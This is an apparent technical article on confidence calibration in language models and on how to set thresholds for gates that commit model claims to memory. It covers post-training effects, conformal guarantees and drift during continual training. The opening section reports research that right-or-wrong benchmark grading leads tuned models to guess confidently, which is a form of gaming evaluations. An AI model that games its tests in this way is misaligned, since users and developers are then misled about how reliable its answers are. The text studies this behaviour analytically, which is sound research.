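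Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess. The researchers suggest telling the model in each question how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for errors to match.

The paper's argument is about incentives, and it doesn't include training experiments to test it. The argument is also a better explanation of why models guess when they don't know the answer than of why they report high confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model could guess a birthday and state 1% confidence without losing points. But it wouldn't gain points for stating 1% either, so the grading gives it no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

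Guessing lets more wrong answers through a gate even if the model's confidence stays the same. Suppose a gate admits 10% of wrong answers, and a model gets 100 questions it can't answer. If the model guesses wrongly on all of them, the gate admits ten wrong answers, whereas it would admit none if the model abstained.

Some of these guesses are easy to detect because the model gives different answers when sampled repeatedly. When Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

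### Answers presented as the model's own

Chat models also rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. The chat template, a fixed layout for a chat model's input, marks which words came from the user and which from the model. The pre-trained models that Kadavath and colleagues studied had no such marks, so their input didn't explicitly show which words were their own.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense gave six open chat models MMLU questions, each with a proposed answer. They put the answer either in the user's message or in the model's earlier reply, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. The last column gives the result of the same test on GPT-5.2.

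| Confidence measure | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.076 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.112 |
| Choice of phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | +0.268 | +0.222 |

The open models showed the same pattern on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without answer options. This pattern is the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model leans towards whatever the user says.

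Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested all four options for each question, including wrong answers the model might never have chosen. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence scores should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to an average of 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They didn't test this explanation or check whether preference training causes the effect.

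This effect makes a gate with a single threshold treat sources unequally. With the average shift for P(True), a claim that scores 0.70 when a user makes it would score about 0.86 as the model's own conclusion. A gate at 0.80 would reject the user's claim but commit the same claim from the model. The shift may also hurt ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't measure AUROC, but they found the largest differences among wrong answers, where some scores rose from near 0 to as much as 0.6.

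### Confidence copied from a better-informed teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It isn't preference training, but developers increasingly use it in post-training. In the form that Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied, the same model plays both parts:

1. The student sees only the question, and writes an answer followed by a confidence score.
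2. The teacher sees the question and extra help, such as a correct solution. It computes how probable each of the student's tokens would be with that help.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including those for the confidence score.

The teacher has seen the solution, so it puts nearly all its probability on a confidence close to 1. The student learns to copy that certainty, but it won't have the solution when it answers real users. If a model solves 40% of problems alone and 95% when shown a solution, this training teaches it to be about 95% confident even when it works alone.

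Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured ranking as the probability that a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as zero, so these figures are lower than AUROC. Each table cell gives the values before and after distillation from expert demonstrations.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Strict ranking |
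|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 31.0% → 49.1% | 0.897 → 0.972 | 0.307 → 0.387 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7% → 67.6% | 0.971 → 0.996 | 0.396 → 0.085 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 33.8% → 45.2% | 0.831 → 0.882 | 0.488 → 0.397 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4% → 67.6% | 0.911 → 0.981 | 0.351 → 0.503 |

Average confidence rose every time, as their theory predicts. Accuracy rose by more than confidence in all four cases, so the gap between the two narrowed. Their own figures therefore don't support their claim that distillation made overconfidence worse. Ranking improved in two cases and got worse in the other two. The drop to 0.085 comes mostly from ties, because a model with an average confidence of 0.996 gives nearly every answer the same score.

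Zhang and colleagues also tested this distillation method, which was designed for models that keep learning, by training Qwen3-8B on tool use and then on chemistry questions. Its accuracy on chemistry held up, but its ECE was 0.513 and its strict ranking only 0.230. So a system that commits claims by training on them may also change the confidence scores its gate depends on, and a threshold tested before an update may not work after it.

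### Which stage of training does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured ECE after each training stage, and their results suggest that instruction tuning harms calibration more than preference training does. They started from LLaMA-7B, an open pre-trained model, and tested it on predicting ordinary text, recalling facts and MMLU. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data made it worse still. Adding RLHF did not worsen it significantly further, even after three passes.

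Instruction examples written by another language model did more harm than those written by human volunteers. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the machine-written examples were more alike.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found nearly the opposite in three versions of Mistral-7B. The pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated, while the version also trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pre-training and instruction tuning use a loss that rewards calibration, as in the example with answers A and B, and DPO doesn't.

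The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Strength of training.** Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. They had found that LoRA reduced the damage from instruction tuning, so it may have limited the damage from RLHF too.
- **Starting point.** Their RLHF began from a model that instruction tuning had already made less calibrated. OpenAI compared a pre-trained model with a finished one, so its result combines every stage.
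- **Source of preferences.** GPT-4 ranked the responses that Zhu and colleagues used, whereas ordinary RLHF relies on human judgements.
- **Measure of confidence.** Zhu and colleagues looked only at token probabilities, so they couldn't have detected a change in stated confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* grouped answers by meaning.

Post-training as a whole still harms calibration in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the pre-trained and chat versions of their six open models on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, average ECE was 0.062 for the pre-trained versions and 0.193 for the chat versions. Using the chat template raised the chat versions' average to 0.220, so the layout accounts for only a small part of the change. ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this the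 effect of instruction tuning, but finished chat models have usually been through preference training too, so the comparison can't separate the two.

The evidence suggests that either stage can damage calibration, and that the details of the training matter more than which stage it is. Zhu's result is good evidence that light RLHF can be harmless, but we can infer little from it about the much heavier training behind a commercial model.

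### Whether the temperature or the ranking changed

For a gate, the kind of damage to the model's confidence matters more than which training stage caused it. A new threshold can compensate for a change in temperature, but if training has made the confidence ranking less accurate, rescaling can't in general restore it.

Even a pure temperature change is dangerous if nobody notices it. Suppose a developer sets a confidence threshold of 0.95 on yes/no questions, and later training sharpens the model's probabilities by the amount that Kadavath and colleagues had to correct. Answers that used to score 0.76 now score 0.95 and pass. To keep the old standard, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 0.9994.

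Most of the studies don't show which kind of damage occurred. When comparing training stages, OpenAI, Kadavath and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration but not how well confidence ranked answers. Leng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured both, but only for stated confidence and on small models.

Much of the damage to token probabilities looks correctable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a pre-trained model as a guide to rescale the confidence of chat models, without labelled answers. ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with instruction tuning and DPO, it fell from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions. However, a lower ECE is only indirect evidence about ranking.

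Some evidence also suggests that chat models keep a usable ranking. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well, both at first and after a further turn. Xie and colleagues' results for P(True) also support this. Neither result includes a comparison with the same models before post-training, so the ranking might have been better then.

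Stated confidence is harder to repair. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested several corrections to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence. On a task about humour in edited news headlines, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.329 to 0.136. Platt scaling, which can shift all the scores up or down as well as stretch them, lowered it to 0.031.

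Platt scaling made GPT-5-mini's confidence accurate on average, as measured by ECE, but that confidence still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. GPT-5-mini scored 0.235 after Platt scaling, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving 50% confidence.

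Another task in the same study shows a limit of temperature scaling. GPT-5-mini's ECE on judgements of emotional tone was 0.624. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.005, but temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.351. When a single score represents the chance of being right, raising the temperature moves that score towards 50% but never below, so temperature scaling can't correct a model that is confident and usually wrong.

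This evidence suggests that post-training changes token probabilities mostly in ways that a new threshold can correct. Stated confidence seems more likely to lose its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, often because so many scores bunch at the top of the scale. The conclusion about token probabilities is tentative, because hardly anyone has measured their AUROC on the same model before and after preference training. A developer who changes or retrains the model behind a gate should first measure AUROC again, and choose a new threshold only if AUROC hasn't fallen substantially.

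### Frontier models in late 2026

Developers of recent models have mostly not published calibration figures like those for GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The reports for all nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. The paper describes the review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases.

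Outside researchers can test the calibration of finished models. Zhang and colleagues compared average stated confidence with accuracy on science questions for a range of leading commercial and open models, and found that nearly all were overconfident. More capable models weren't reliably better calibrated. Dai and Wang's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro fit the same pattern. But outsiders usually can't get the pre-trained version of a commercial model, so they can't tell how much of this overconfidence comes from preference training.

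Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score. They consider AUROC less useful for deployed models because it stays the same when all of a model's confidence scores are inflated equally. This objection is fair when a person must decide whether to trust a single answer marked 90%, but a gate depends mainly on ranking, which AUROC measures. To support gates, developers would need to publish both AUROC and a calibration score, and say which measure of confidence they used.

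## How many errors a threshold lets through

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. A confidence gate does the same, but it commits a claim instead of answering a question. Research on selective prediction goes back to the 1950s, so developers have well-tested ways to choose a threshold and work out how many errors will pass it.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

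The right threshold depends on how much an error costs. Suppose that committing a true claim gains $G$, committing a false one loses $L$, and rejecting a claim gains and loses nothing. If the claim has probability $p$ of being true, committing it gains on average

$$pG - (1-p)L.$$

This is zero or more when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

For example, suppose a correct notice period in memory saves a company 5 minutes of rereading a contract, and a wrong one leads to 95 minutes of sorting out a missed deadline. The system should then commit the claim if its probability of being true is at least 95/(5 + 95) = 0.95.

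Researchers call this Chow's rule. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule for a pattern recognition system and showed how to calculate its error rate from how often it rejects inputs.

Kalai and colleagues' proposal for grading language models leads to the same rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Putting $G = 1$ and $L = t/(1-t)$ into Chow's rule gives

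$$\frac{t/(1-t)}{1 + t/(1-t)} = t,$$

so a model gets the best average score by answering only when its chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which doesn't match their formula.) Some exams also deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT.

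The calculation also works backwards, from a threshold to the ratio of harm to benefit that would justify it. A gate at 0.95 makes sense if committing a false claim does 19 times as much harm as committing a true one does good, and a gate at 0.99 makes sense if it does 99 times as much. A developer who copies a threshold from earlier work is making a judgement about this ratio, perhaps without realising it.

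The system will use a stored claim many times, which multiplies the gain if the claim is true as well as the loss if it is false. Repeated use alone is therefore no reason to set a stricter threshold for stored claims than for replies. The threshold should rise if the harm grows faster than the benefit, for example because a stored error leads to new errors or because nobody can remove it from the weights.

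Some gates can also send a claim to a person to check. If a check takes $c$ minutes and always gives the right verdict, checking gains $pG - c$ on average, because the system then commits the claim only if it is true. Committing without a check is better when $p$ is above $1 - c/L$, and checking is better than rejecting when $p$ is above $c/G$. With the contract figures and a 2-minute check, the system should commit above 0.979, check between 0.40 and 0.979, and reject below 0.40. Having a quick check available therefore raises the threshold for committing a claim unchecked.

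All of this assumes that the true probability is available, but a gate has only the model's confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. For a confidence gate, this could mean a separate threshold for each subject.

When confidence is perfectly calibrated, the threshold sets an upper limit on the error rate. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that a threshold of 0.8 then keeps the error rate of the selected answers below 20%. The rate can be far lower, because many of those answers score well above the threshold. For example, if a threshold of 0.90 on calibrated confidence admits 50 claims at 0.91 and 50 at 0.99, about 5 of the 100 will be wrong.

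Unless the system stores each claim's confidence, it can't later tell a claim at 0.91 from one at 0.99. Kurbucz showed that turning calibrated scores into yes-or-no labels can bias a later statistical estimate, and that using the scores themselves avoids this bias. That result concerns regression, but it suggests that a memory should keep each claim's confidence.

### The risk-coverage curve

Developers often can't put numbers on $G$ and $L$, but they can still choose a threshold by comparing the results that each possible one would give. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this choice the risk-coverage trade-off. Coverage is the share of candidates that the gate admits, and risk here is the false share, meaning the share of admitted candidates that are wrong.

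To draw the curve, a developer sorts labelled answers from most to least confident, admits them one at a time, and records after each one what share of the admitted answers are wrong. The table shows the results for two invented models that each get three of five answers right. The first model's answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The second model's three right answers all come before its two wrong ones.

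| Answers admitted | Coverage | False share, first model | False share, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The average of each false share column is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. It is 0.197 for the first model and 0.13 for the second. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the false share. When the first model's gate lets through three answers instead of four, its false share rises from 25% to 33%, because the dropped answer is correct.

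Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off on image classifiers. One of them was right on 93.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, and they used half of the labelled test images to choose thresholds for several target error rates. The results on the other half were:

| Target false share | Coverage | Actual false share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
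| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Lowering the target error rate from 5% to 1% reduced coverage by about 17 percentage points. The choice of confidence measure also mattered. At 60% coverage on the larger ImageNet collection, 10% of accepted answers were wrong when the measure was the probability of the top class, and more than 20% were wrong when it was the variation between repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The same method works for language models, though the figures will differ.

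Even a perfect ranking lets some errors through if the gate admits a larger share of answers than the model gets right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this limit as a benchmark. For a model with accuracy $a$ and a gate with coverage $c$ (the share of answers it admits), the lowest possible share of errors among the admitted answers is zero when $c \le a$ and $1 - a/c$ when $c > a$. If a model is right 70% of the time and its gate admits 90% of its answers, at least 22% of the admitted answers will be wrong.

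*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A developer can set the highest acceptable false share and admit as many candidates as possible within it. If people must check every rejected candidate and have time to check only 20% of all candidates, it makes more sense to fix coverage at 80% and minimise the false share. Vishwakarma and colleagues developed a pseudo-labelling method that learns both the confidence scores and the thresholds and lets the developer set the level of error.

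### Error pass rate and false share

The error pass rate is the share of all wrong candidates that the gate admits. It measures how well the gate filters, but not how reliable the resulting memory or training set is. The false share measures that reliability, and it also depends on how many candidates were wrong to begin with.

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $T$ the share of right candidates that the gate admits, and $F$ the error pass rate. Of all candidates, a share $Ta$ is right and admitted, and a share $F(1-a)$ is wrong and admitted. So

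$$\text{false share} = \frac{F(1-a)}{Ta + F(1-a)}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates and a gate that admits 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Model's accuracy | Right and admitted | Wrong and admitted | Coverage | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720 | 30 | 75% | 4.0% |
| 70% | 560 | 90 | 65% | 13.8% |
| 50% | 400 | 150 | 55% | 27.3% |
| 30% | 240 | 210 | 45% | 46.7% |
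| 10% | 80 | 270 | 35% | 77.1% |

The gate stops 70% of the errors in every row, but the share of admitted candidates that are wrong rises as the model's accuracy falls. At 70% accuracy, 90 of the 650 admitted candidates are wrong, and at 30% accuracy, 210 of 450 are. This share more than triples while coverage falls only from 65% to 45%, so the drop in coverage is only a mild warning.

The same formula looks simpler as odds, meaning the number of wrong candidates for each right one:

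$$\text{odds after the gate} = \frac{F}{T} \times \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

This gate admits 30% of errors and 80% of right answers, so it multiplies the odds of error by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, whatever the subject. For only 5% of admitted answers to be wrong, a gate that admits 80% of right answers could let through at most 9.8% of errors if the model is 70% accurate, and at most 1.8% if it is 30% accurate.

The table assumes that $T$ and $F$ stay the same as accuracy falls, which isn't always true. If a model were well calibrated within every subject, it would be less confident on subjects it knew badly. A gate at 0.90 would then reject most of its answers on those subjects, and fewer than 10% of the ones it admitted would be wrong. The table describes a model whose confidence doesn't fall enough to match its accuracy. The next section covers how often real models are confidently wrong.

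This problem matters more for a system that keeps learning than for one that only answers questions. The claims most worth learning are often about subjects the model doesn't know yet, such as a new product or a recent change in the law, and an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on those subjects. Suppose 900 candidates come from familiar subjects, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 100 come from an unfamiliar one, where it is right 30% of the time. The same gate admits 720 candidates, of which 48 are wrong, a fairly low 6.7%. But 21 of those errors are among the 45 admitted claims about the unfamiliar subject, so 47% of the claims admitted on that subject are wrong.

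### What recalibration changes

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy better. Many methods apply a single increasing function to every score, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. As Rabanser and Papernot point out, the gate therefore admits the same answers as before at any given coverage, with the same errors.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves a closely related result for systems in which a language model scores several answers and picks the one with the highest score. Rescaling can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but it can't change which answer ranks first, except by breaking ties.

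Recalibration can reduce the errors a gate admits at a fixed threshold, but it does so by moving the gate to another point on the same risk-coverage curve. The overconfident model in the first section's table scored every answer 0.97 or 0.99, so a gate at 0.90 would admit all 100, including 20 errors. If recalibration changes 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.97 to 0.20, the same gate admits 80 answers with 4 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.98 without recalibration would admit the same 80 answers. Recalibration does, however, let the developer set the threshold by Chow's rule.

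Temperature scaling is a partial exception, since it can change the order when there are more than two options, as mentioned earlier. Here is an example with three options on each of two questions:

| | Probabilities before | Top probability before | Top probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Question B | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

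The answer to B ranks higher before scaling and lower afterwards. A higher temperature moves probability towards the less likely options, and B has two of these with substantial probability, while A has only one. In practice the effect on selection is usually small. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three image classifiers on 100 classes of photograph, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but barely changed how close the gate came to a perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order of the answers.

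Some recalibration methods make selection worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with one value, so a gate can no longer separate the answers in that range. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for selective prediction.

Recalibration can change the selection if it uses information besides the score. In the earlier example, the model's confidence of 0.80 was too low in geography and too high in medicine. Correcting each subject separately would give 0.95 for geography and 0.65 for medicine, so a gate at 0.90 would admit only the geography answers. But extra information doesn't always help. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* notes that a correction based on response length can reorder answers without ranking them any better.

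### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer can avoid relying on the model's calibration by choosing the threshold from labelled examples. One way is to take the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the admitted examples are wrong. But that threshold may have met the limit by luck, especially if few examples scored above it. Several methods account for this and give a mathematical guarantee on the error rate.

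Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees, with a probability the developer chooses, that the false share stays below a target. It searches through possible thresholds and calculates how high the false share could plausibly be, given the errors among the admitted examples. The calculation is simplest when the threshold is fixed in advance and the sample contains no errors. If the false share were $b$, the chance that $n$ admitted answers were all right would be $(1-b)^n$. With $b = 0.05$, this chance drops below 5% at $n = 59$, so a developer needs 59 admitted answers without an error to be 95% sure that the false share is below 5%.

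Other methods come from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that give statistical guarantees for any model by comparing new cases with labelled ones. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used one to decide when a Gemini Pro model should say "I don't know". The model answered each question several times and then judged which of its own answers agreed, and the system abstained if too few did. With $n$ labelled questions and an error limit $\alpha$, they chose the lowest threshold for which

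$$\frac{\text{wrong answers admitted} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong answers. The method kept errors within the limit in tests on question answering. However, the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined to answer. If the gate admits only 20% of candidates, errors on 5% of all candidates would make up a quarter of what it admits. This difference matters for a memory, which keeps only the admitted claims.

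Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, limit the false share itself. Their method works on a batch of new candidates:

1. The developer collects answers from the model and labels each one right or wrong. Some of them go towards training a small model that predicts correctness, and the other $n$ set the threshold.
2. The system gives a score to each of these $n$ answers and to each of the $m$ new candidates.
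3. For each new candidate, it counts the labelled answers that are wrong and score at least as high. It adds 1 to this count and divides by $n + 1$, which gives a value $p$. A low $p$ means that wrong answers rarely score so high.
4. It sorts the candidates by $p$, lowest first, and compares the value in position $k$ with $\alpha k/m$, where $\alpha$ is the target false share.
5. It finds the last position at which $p$ is within this limit, and admits every candidate up to that point. If there is no such position, it admits nothing.

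Suppose we have 99 labelled answers for setting the threshold, 30 of them wrong, and ten new candidates. With a target of 10%, the limit at position $k$ is $0.01k$.

| Position | Wrong labelled answers scoring as high | $p$ | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
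| 6 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.07 | no |

The last three candidates have even higher values and also exceed the limit, so the system admits the first five. The fifth candidate shows why this works. Its $p$ of 0.05 means that about 5% of all candidates should be wrong and score at least that high. Five of the ten is 50% of candidates, so the estimated false share among those admitted is 5%/50% = 10%. Admitting a sixth would raise the estimate to 9%/60% = 15%.

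The guarantee is that the share of admitted claims that are false will average at most 10% over many repetitions with new labelled examples and new batches. The share can exceed 10% in a single batch or subject, and an individual admitted claim can have less than a 90% chance of being true.

Batches in which the system admits nothing count as having a false share of zero. If a gate decides on one candidate at a time, the method therefore limits only the chance that a candidate is both wrong and admitted, which is the weaker guarantee that conformal abstention provides. To limit the false share, a system should collect candidates and decide on them together, perhaps once a day.

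Strict targets need many labelled answers. With $n$ labelled answers, the lowest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so the system can admit candidates only if it admits at least a share $1/(\alpha(n+1))$ of the batch. For a target of 1%, it must admit every candidate or none if it has 99 labelled answers, and at least half or none if it has 199.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is a poor guide, but the gate then admits very few answers. If 30% of answers are wrong and confidence is unrelated to correctness, a gate with a 10% target will reject nearly everything. The proof assumes that no two candidates have the same score. Gui and colleagues suggest adding small random numbers to break ties, but for a model that gives 95% confidence to nearly half its answers, this makes the choice among those answers random.

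The guarantee is also only as reliable as the labels. In their question-answering tests, Gui and colleagues counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. An answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the crucial fact wrong.

### When the questions or the model change

These guarantees hold only if the new cases resemble the labelled ones. The conformal methods specifically require exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to fall at any position among the labelled scores, so counting the wrong labelled answers above a candidate threshold gives a fair estimate of future errors.

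The earlier table shows what happens if the condition fails. Suppose a developer chooses a threshold using familiar questions, on which the model is 90% accurate. The false share is 4%, within the 5% target. Users then start asking about a subject on which the model is only 30% accurate. Even if the gate still stops 70% of errors, the false share on that subject is 46.7%. The guarantee no longer applies, although the mathematics behind it is still correct.

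When a system keeps training, the condition can fail because either the questions or the model changes. Gui and colleagues treat the model as fixed, but each training update changes a model's confidence scores, even for questions unrelated to the new training.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured the effect on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on a series of tasks and tested it with prediction sets. A prediction set contains every answer option whose probability is above a threshold, which the developer chooses so that the set includes the right answer 90% of the time. (Conformal researchers call this inclusion rate "coverage", but it isn't the share of candidates that a gate admits.)

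When the researchers kept the original thresholds, the inclusion rate fell much faster than accuracy. In the worst case, inclusion fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across seven series of classification and multiple-choice tasks, inclusion fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. A developer who checked only accuracy after each update would have missed most of the decline.

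After training on an unrelated task, a small model's inclusion rate fell from 87% to 34% on a test of whether one sentence implies another, while its accuracy barely changed. This is one of the most striking examples, but it is weaker than it looks, because the model started at only 30% accuracy on a task with three options and so had no skill to lose. The results for the larger Llama-3 8B are better evidence. It lost 24.6 points of inclusion on average and only 4.0 points of accuracy.

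Ten standard methods for preserving old skills during training didn't solve the problem. In the hardest series, the best of them cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but the inclusion rate still fell by 22.8 points. Choosing new thresholds worked much better, as these results for Llama-3 8B on the same series show:

| What the researchers did after each update | Points of inclusion lost |
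|---|---|
| Kept the original thresholds | 33.1 |
| Chose one threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| Chose a new temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| Chose one threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Chose a new threshold for each task | 1.8 |

For the last method, the researchers held out 200 labelled examples per task from training. After each update, they rescored these examples with the new model and reset the threshold. With only 50 examples per task, the loss was 4.8 points. A single threshold for all tasks did worse because it keeps only the average inclusion rate on target, so some tasks can fall well below the target.

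These figures are for prediction sets, so they don't show how much the share of false claims among those admitted by a gate would rise. But a gate has the same weakness, because it also compares changing scores with a fixed threshold. The repair doesn't show that the model still ranks options well, because a lower threshold raises the inclusion rate by putting more options into each set. If the ranking has become worse, a gate can meet its error target again only by admitting fewer claims.

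Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, trained models on five groups of trivia questions, one subject after another, and then varied the mix of subjects in the test. When entertainment questions, which were harder for the model, dominated the test, the inclusion rate fell below its target. When geography questions dominated, the rate rose above the target. Geography questions were relatively easy for the model, and geography was the last subject it had trained on.

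Their remedy estimates the mix of subjects from the wording of the new questions, without needing labels for them, then gives more weight to labelled examples from the subjects that have become common. The estimated number of questions in each subject was off by 1% to 11% on average when one subject dominated, and the inclusion rate returned close to its target. But the method needs labelled examples from every subject, so it can't help with a new one. The system also has to generate new answers to the labelled questions after every round of training.

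Reweighting can correct a threshold, but a change in the questions can also make the ranking worse, which no choice of threshold can fix. When Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures, the gates' rankings fell further and further short of a perfect ranking.

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) offers a guarantee for models that train continuously. The system tests each new case against the current model before training on it, so no case affects the model it helps test. For a target inclusion rate of 90%, the proven minimum is 80%, no matter how the model changes. But the guarantee still assumes that the cases themselves are exchangeable, and the system must find out the true answer to each one, which a deployed assistant seldom does. To keep a guarantee, the assistant's developer would have to pay for checks on a random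 sample of recent candidates in every subject the gate covers, and score that sample again after each update.

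## Errors that models make with high confidence

The examples in the last section assumed that a gate admits 30% of wrong answers. The real figure depends on how often the model makes confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose confidence is above the gate's threshold. Models can make these errors when they have learned something false, but they also make them on questions that they can answer correctly. A harmless change to the prompt can be enough to cause one.

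### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these errors in open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Later that year much the same group ran a larger study, which Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) published as *HACK*. Its main experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The procedure had four steps:

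1. The researchers asked each question six times, once taking the most probable words and five times with some randomness. If all six answers matched the reference answer, they counted the model as knowing it. If none did, they counted the model as not knowing it. At most about 5% of questions fell in between, and they left these out.
2. They put a different text before each known question and collected the questions that the model now got wrong.
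3. They measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer in three ways: the probability of its first token, the gap between that probability and the next most probable token's, and semantic entropy.
4. They compared each measure with a threshold.

None of the texts added to the prompts asks for a wrong answer. In one, a child wants help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students only need to pass a test. Others tell the model to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions whose answers they knew, depending on the model, the text and the question set. The added texts may not explain all of these errors, because the knowledge test included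 three worked examples and the later prompts included only one.

The threshold $T^*$ is the value of $t$ that minimises the number of misplaced answers:

$$\#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty above } t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty below } t\}$$

The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for this calculation. With the natural mix, in which wrong answers are rare, the threshold was lower and more errors counted as certain. They chose the balanced version to avoid being accused of inflating the result.

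Even so, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the threshold. The table gives the shares for four of the models.

| Model | TriviaQA, first-token probability | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, first-token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.6% | 11.2% | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 22.4% | 22.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
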